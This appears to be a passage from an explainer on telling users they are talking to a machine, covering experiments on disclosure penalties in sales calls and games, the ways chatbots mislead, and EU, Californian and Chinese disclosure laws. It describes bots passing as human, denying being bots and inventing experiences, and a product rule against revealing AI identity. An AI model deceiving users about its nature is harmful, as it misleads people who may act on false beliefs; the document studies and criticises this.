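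## Disclosure experiments and laws: telling users they are talking to a machine

SOPHIE's developers have no reason to hide that the patient is a machine. But a sales bot may do better if customers think it is a person, which gives the company a reason not to tell them. Two experiments from 2019 tested the effect of disclosure, which means telling people that they are talking to a machine. Both found that bots did substantially worse when people were told.

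### Sales calls

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were clients of a financial services company, and the researchers also varied whether and when customers learned that the caller was a bot (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*). The calls were highly structured, so the bot did not need to be good at open-ended conversation.

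Bots that kept quiet about what they were sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a bot, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%. A bot that would otherwise have sold to 20 customers in every hundred would then sell to about four. Compared with an inexperienced worker, the disclosed bot's sales were at most

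4 × (1 − 0.797) ≈ 0.81,

or about a fifth lower. Disclosure therefore took the bot from the level of the company's good salespeople to below that of its novices.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it, had much shorter calls, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute the penalty to a subjective bias against machines, since the bots were objectively competent. The bots were competent at making sales, but the experiment doesn't show that customers who bought from an undisclosed bot were better off for it. It is hard to call hanging up a mistake when someone may simply not want to discuss a loan with a machine.

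It also matters that the company called the customers. A person who opens a chatbot has already decided to talk to a machine, so the size of the penalty probably doesn't carry over to ordinary chatbot use.

Previous experience with AI and later disclosure both weakened the effect. Luo and colleagues present late disclosure as a useful strategy for companies. It is less attractive for customers, because they learn they were talking to a machine after the conversation has had most of its influence on them.

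### The same partner under two labels

The sales experiment compared bots that did and didn't identify themselves. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, also mislabelled human partners as bots. Their 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

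About half the participants played with a person, and the rest played with a learning algorithm called S++. In each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and others the opposite.

Overall, participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% of rounds with people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues put the cost of disclosure at about ten percentage points. If the "bot" label cost ten points with either kind of partner, those averages imply roughly the following rates of cooperation:

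| Actual partner | Participants believed it was a person | Participants believed it was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 46% (170 participants) | 36% (180) |
| Bot | 51% (160) | 41% (188) |

The percentages in the table are estimates, but they fit the researchers' account that a bot did better than a real person when it passed as human and worse when it disclosed that it was a bot.

The label made no significant difference in the first round. By the second and third rounds, participants were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot even when it had made the same moves as a supposed person. This prejudice remained after fifty rounds. Pairs that included the bot that was labelled as a bot eventually cooperated as much as human pairs, but only because cooperation between people declined over the game.

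The bot's learning may have added to the penalty. S++ tracks its expected payoff and becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation as that payoff falls. The expected payoff fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more often. A little initial suspicion could therefore have made the bot less cooperative, which would have given people more reason to be suspicious.

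The researchers tried a remedy that required no deception. They told another 190 participants that they were playing a bot, but added that people tend to do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved much like those who had been told only that it was a bot.

Participants in this experiment saw moves in a game but did not chat, so the results show how the word "bot" affects cooperation, not how human-like conversation affects it. The game also provides a clearer measure of benefit than the sales calls did. Participants who cooperated more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.58 when their partner was a bot.

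### Could people agree not to know?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might accept being deceived if they valued the better results it brings enough. A bot can't ask for permission at the time, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to consent beforehand, through a general policy that lets machines hide their nature in certain situations.

The researchers compare undisclosed bots to orchestra auditions in which a screen hides the musicians from the jury. Jurors accept not knowing who is playing because the knowledge might bias them. The researchers acknowledge that hidden bots are harder to justify, but their comparison leaves out an important difference. The screen doesn't change the music the jury wants to judge, whereas someone who confides in a stranger online may want a person to have heard them, which a bot can't provide however good its reply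 is.

In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded to the experiment by supporting a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. That would cover the sales calls, but it might allow a multiplayer game to leave its bots unidentified if players have agreed that some opponents will be bots.

### Does the penalty persist?

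Both experiments predate the chatbots that most people have used, and Luo and colleagues' finding about prior experience suggests that the penalty could shrink as AI becomes familiar. It hadn't disappeared by 2025, at least for emotional support. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies about emotional situations in their lives. The researchers attributed some replies to a person and others to an AI, and participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a person had written them.

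Participants also rated a supposedly human reply lower when they thought AI had helped with it. This weakens the commercial case for secrecy, because the advantage of an unlabelled bot depends on people assuming that unlabelled messages come from humans. As fewer people assume this, companies gain less from hiding their bots, and people who write their own messages also come under suspicion.

A disclosure rule can protect those people if enough companies obey it. Suppose half of the accounts on a service are bots. If 90% of the bots carry a label, an unlabelled account has a

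0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%

chance of being a bot. If only half carry one, the chance is 33%.

The disclosure penalty varies. Most of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants wanted a more human-like chatbot even though they knew they were talking to a machine. What people lose from disclosure presumably depends on what they wanted from a person.

### Three ways to mislead

A chatbot can mislead people about its nature by claiming to be human, by inventing personal experiences, or by writing in a style that suggests a person without saying anything false. A notice that the user is talking to AI addresses some of these better than others.

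| What the chatbot does | Example | Effect of an AI notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a false identity | "No, I'm a real person" | Contradicts the claim, if the user believes the notice |
| Invents an experience | "I failed mine twice" | Exposes claims that no machine could truthfully make |
| Writes like a person | "nooo. was it the roundabout", after a pause | Corrects the belief that a person is typing |

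A chatbot's false claim to be human is the easiest kind of false statement to recognise, but a notice at the start of the chat may not be enough to correct it. A user who asks "are you a bot?" an hour later has either missed the notice or begun to doubt it. If the chatbot says no, it contradicts the notice with a more recent lie. Disclosure therefore works only if the chatbot also answers the question truthfully.

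Telling users that they are talking to a machine helps them detect only some invented experiences. Meena's output included a claim that it surfed regularly in southern Arizona, which anyone who knew that Meena was a program could recognize as false. But a notice doesn't help users judge claims that could be true of some chatbots and false of others, such as "I checked this against the latest medical guidelines" or "I've helped lots of people through this."

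Claims about feelings are even harder to address through disclosure, because people who know that a speaker is an AI can still believe different things about its inner life. The models that Ishikawa and colleagues trained to claim feelings still said they were AI when asked, so a label would have given users no new information.

A chatbot's style can mislead people without any false statement to correct. The question about the roundabout contains almost no factual claim, and lower-case letters and a typing delay contain none, but together they can lead someone to believe they are talking to a friend. Disclosure corrects that belief, so it works quite well against impersonation by style alone.

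Disclosure doesn't necessarily remove the influence of a chatbot's style. A chatty manner made Liao and Sundar's health assistant more credible even though participants believed it was an AI. If the worry is that a friendly manner makes bad advice persuasive, disclosing that the adviser is a machine doesn't tell users whether its advice is good. The verification button in the same experiment comes closer to what they need.

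### What the law requires

Laws on disclosure mostly deal with mistaken identity. They differ in which chatbots they cover and in how often users need a reminder.

| Law | In force since | Chatbots covered | Repeated reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Nearly all that interact directly with people | In riskier settings, according to guidelines |
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Bots that mislead people online to sell something or influence a vote | None |
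| California's companion-chatbot law | January 2026 | Chatbots for ongoing social relationships | Every three hours for known minors |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Services for ongoing emotional interaction | Every two hours, about time spent |

The European rule is the broadest. It requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (ai-act-law.eu, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). Another exception, for authorised criminal investigations, could cover an undercover bot.

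The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before the rule was due to apply. It took effect on 27 July and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It didn't delay the duty to tell people they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes only one grace period within the article, for machine-readable marks on the output of systems already on the market. That period ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

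The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine. They must do so no later than the first interaction. In most cases a single prominent notice is enough, such as a greeting in which the chatbot says it is AI. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is the label "assistant", which could describe a person. "This system uses LLMs" isn't enough on its own either, because it names a technology without making clear what the user is talking to.

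The guidelines are not binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but according to the covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was available. The disclosure duty could take effect before then.

Under the guidelines, the exception for obvious cases should apply only where there is almost no doubt that the user is talking to a machine. A coding tool that only professional developers can use may qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website doesn't. Providers have to consider the chatbot's writing style, its voice and whether its profile picture shows a person, since all of these can make it less obvious that the chatbot is a machine. A more human-like public chatbot is therefore less likely to be exempt from disclosure.

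The Commission expects more than one notice in some settings. Companion chatbots are likely to need periodic reminders because users may become attached to them, and systems that give health or financial advice are likely to need them too. The Commission also says in its guidelines that a system must disclose that it is a machine whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the user is confused. But it warns against giving so many notices that people stop reading them.

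Under these rules, a European company could not repeat the undisclosed sales calls in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Disclosing at the end of the call would also break the rules, because the notice must come by the first interaction. Lawmakers have in effect accepted lost sales so that customers know a machine is calling.

California's older law, Senate Bill 1001, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone using a bot can avoid liability by disclosing that it is one. The law applies to websites and apps, so it wouldn't cover ordinary telephone calls like those in the sales experiment.

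California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, regulates companion chatbots and does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must clearly state that it is artificial. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must say it is AI even when no reasonable person would mistake it for a human. By default, it must also repeat this and suggest a break to minors at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The law does not cover customer-service bots. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

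China's rules also single out emotional relationships. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless these involve such interaction. A public companion app built on AnthroDial would almost certainly be covered.

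Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, not a natural person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must add a conspicuous reminder, such as a pop-up, that AI generated the content. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind users to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users, but under the full text of the article it applies to all users.

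The Chinese measures go beyond disclosure in ways that the other laws in the table mostly don't. Providers may not flatter users so heavily that they become emotionally dependent, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. The chatbot has to stop when a user asks to leave. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, even clearly labelled ones. These rules address the risk that someone who knows a companion is a machine will still come to depend on it. The fines are small compared with Europe's, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a service to close.

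### When both sides know it is a fiction

If a user asks a chatbot to play a retired sailor and it says "I lost two fingers off Cape Horn", the sentence is false but doesn't seem to deceive anyone. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, or at least trying to, and the user knows that no sailor exists. Similarly, nobody takes an actor's lines in a play as the actor's own testimony. By this argument, all three ways of misleading become harmless once the user has agreed to the fiction, because the user asked for the made-up past and the human style.

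The argument explains why SOPHIE can describe symptoms without lying to the clinician, but it holds only while the user knows that the conversation is fiction and the false statements stay within that fiction. If the sailor recommends a dose of medicine and the user plans to take it, the agreement to treat the conversation as fiction doesn't cover that recommendation.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, so role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying. Companies may give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. This is nearly the opposite of AnthroDial's rule against revealing an AI identity.

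It can be hard for a chatbot to tell whether a user who asks if it is real is asking sincerely. Suppose a user has spent three weeks talking to a character called Tom and writes, "Tom, tell me honestly, are you real?" That could be the next line of a love story or the first sign that the user has lost track of the fiction. Taking a playful question as sincere spoils a scene that the user can restart, but taking a sincere question as playful means lying to someone who may be making decisions about money or relationships based on the answer. The second mistake is usually much worse, so a chatbot that is unsure has good reason to step out of character.

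The Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by calling for disclosure whenever someone asks what the system is, with no exception for role-play. They treat a computer-controlled character in a single-player game as obviously artificial, provided the game makes clear to all its users, including vulnerable ones, that nobody else can be playing. A companion app that sends messages at odd hours and pauses as if to type does not make this clear. It could show a permanent label beside the conversation, which would let Tom stay in character most of the time without requiring the user to remember an earlier disclosure.

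Agreement also covers only the people who gave it. A user might knowingly ask an AI agent to phone a restaurant in the user's own voice and manner, but the person who answers has not agreed to anything. Under the guidelines, agents should therefore tell the people they deal with that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting.
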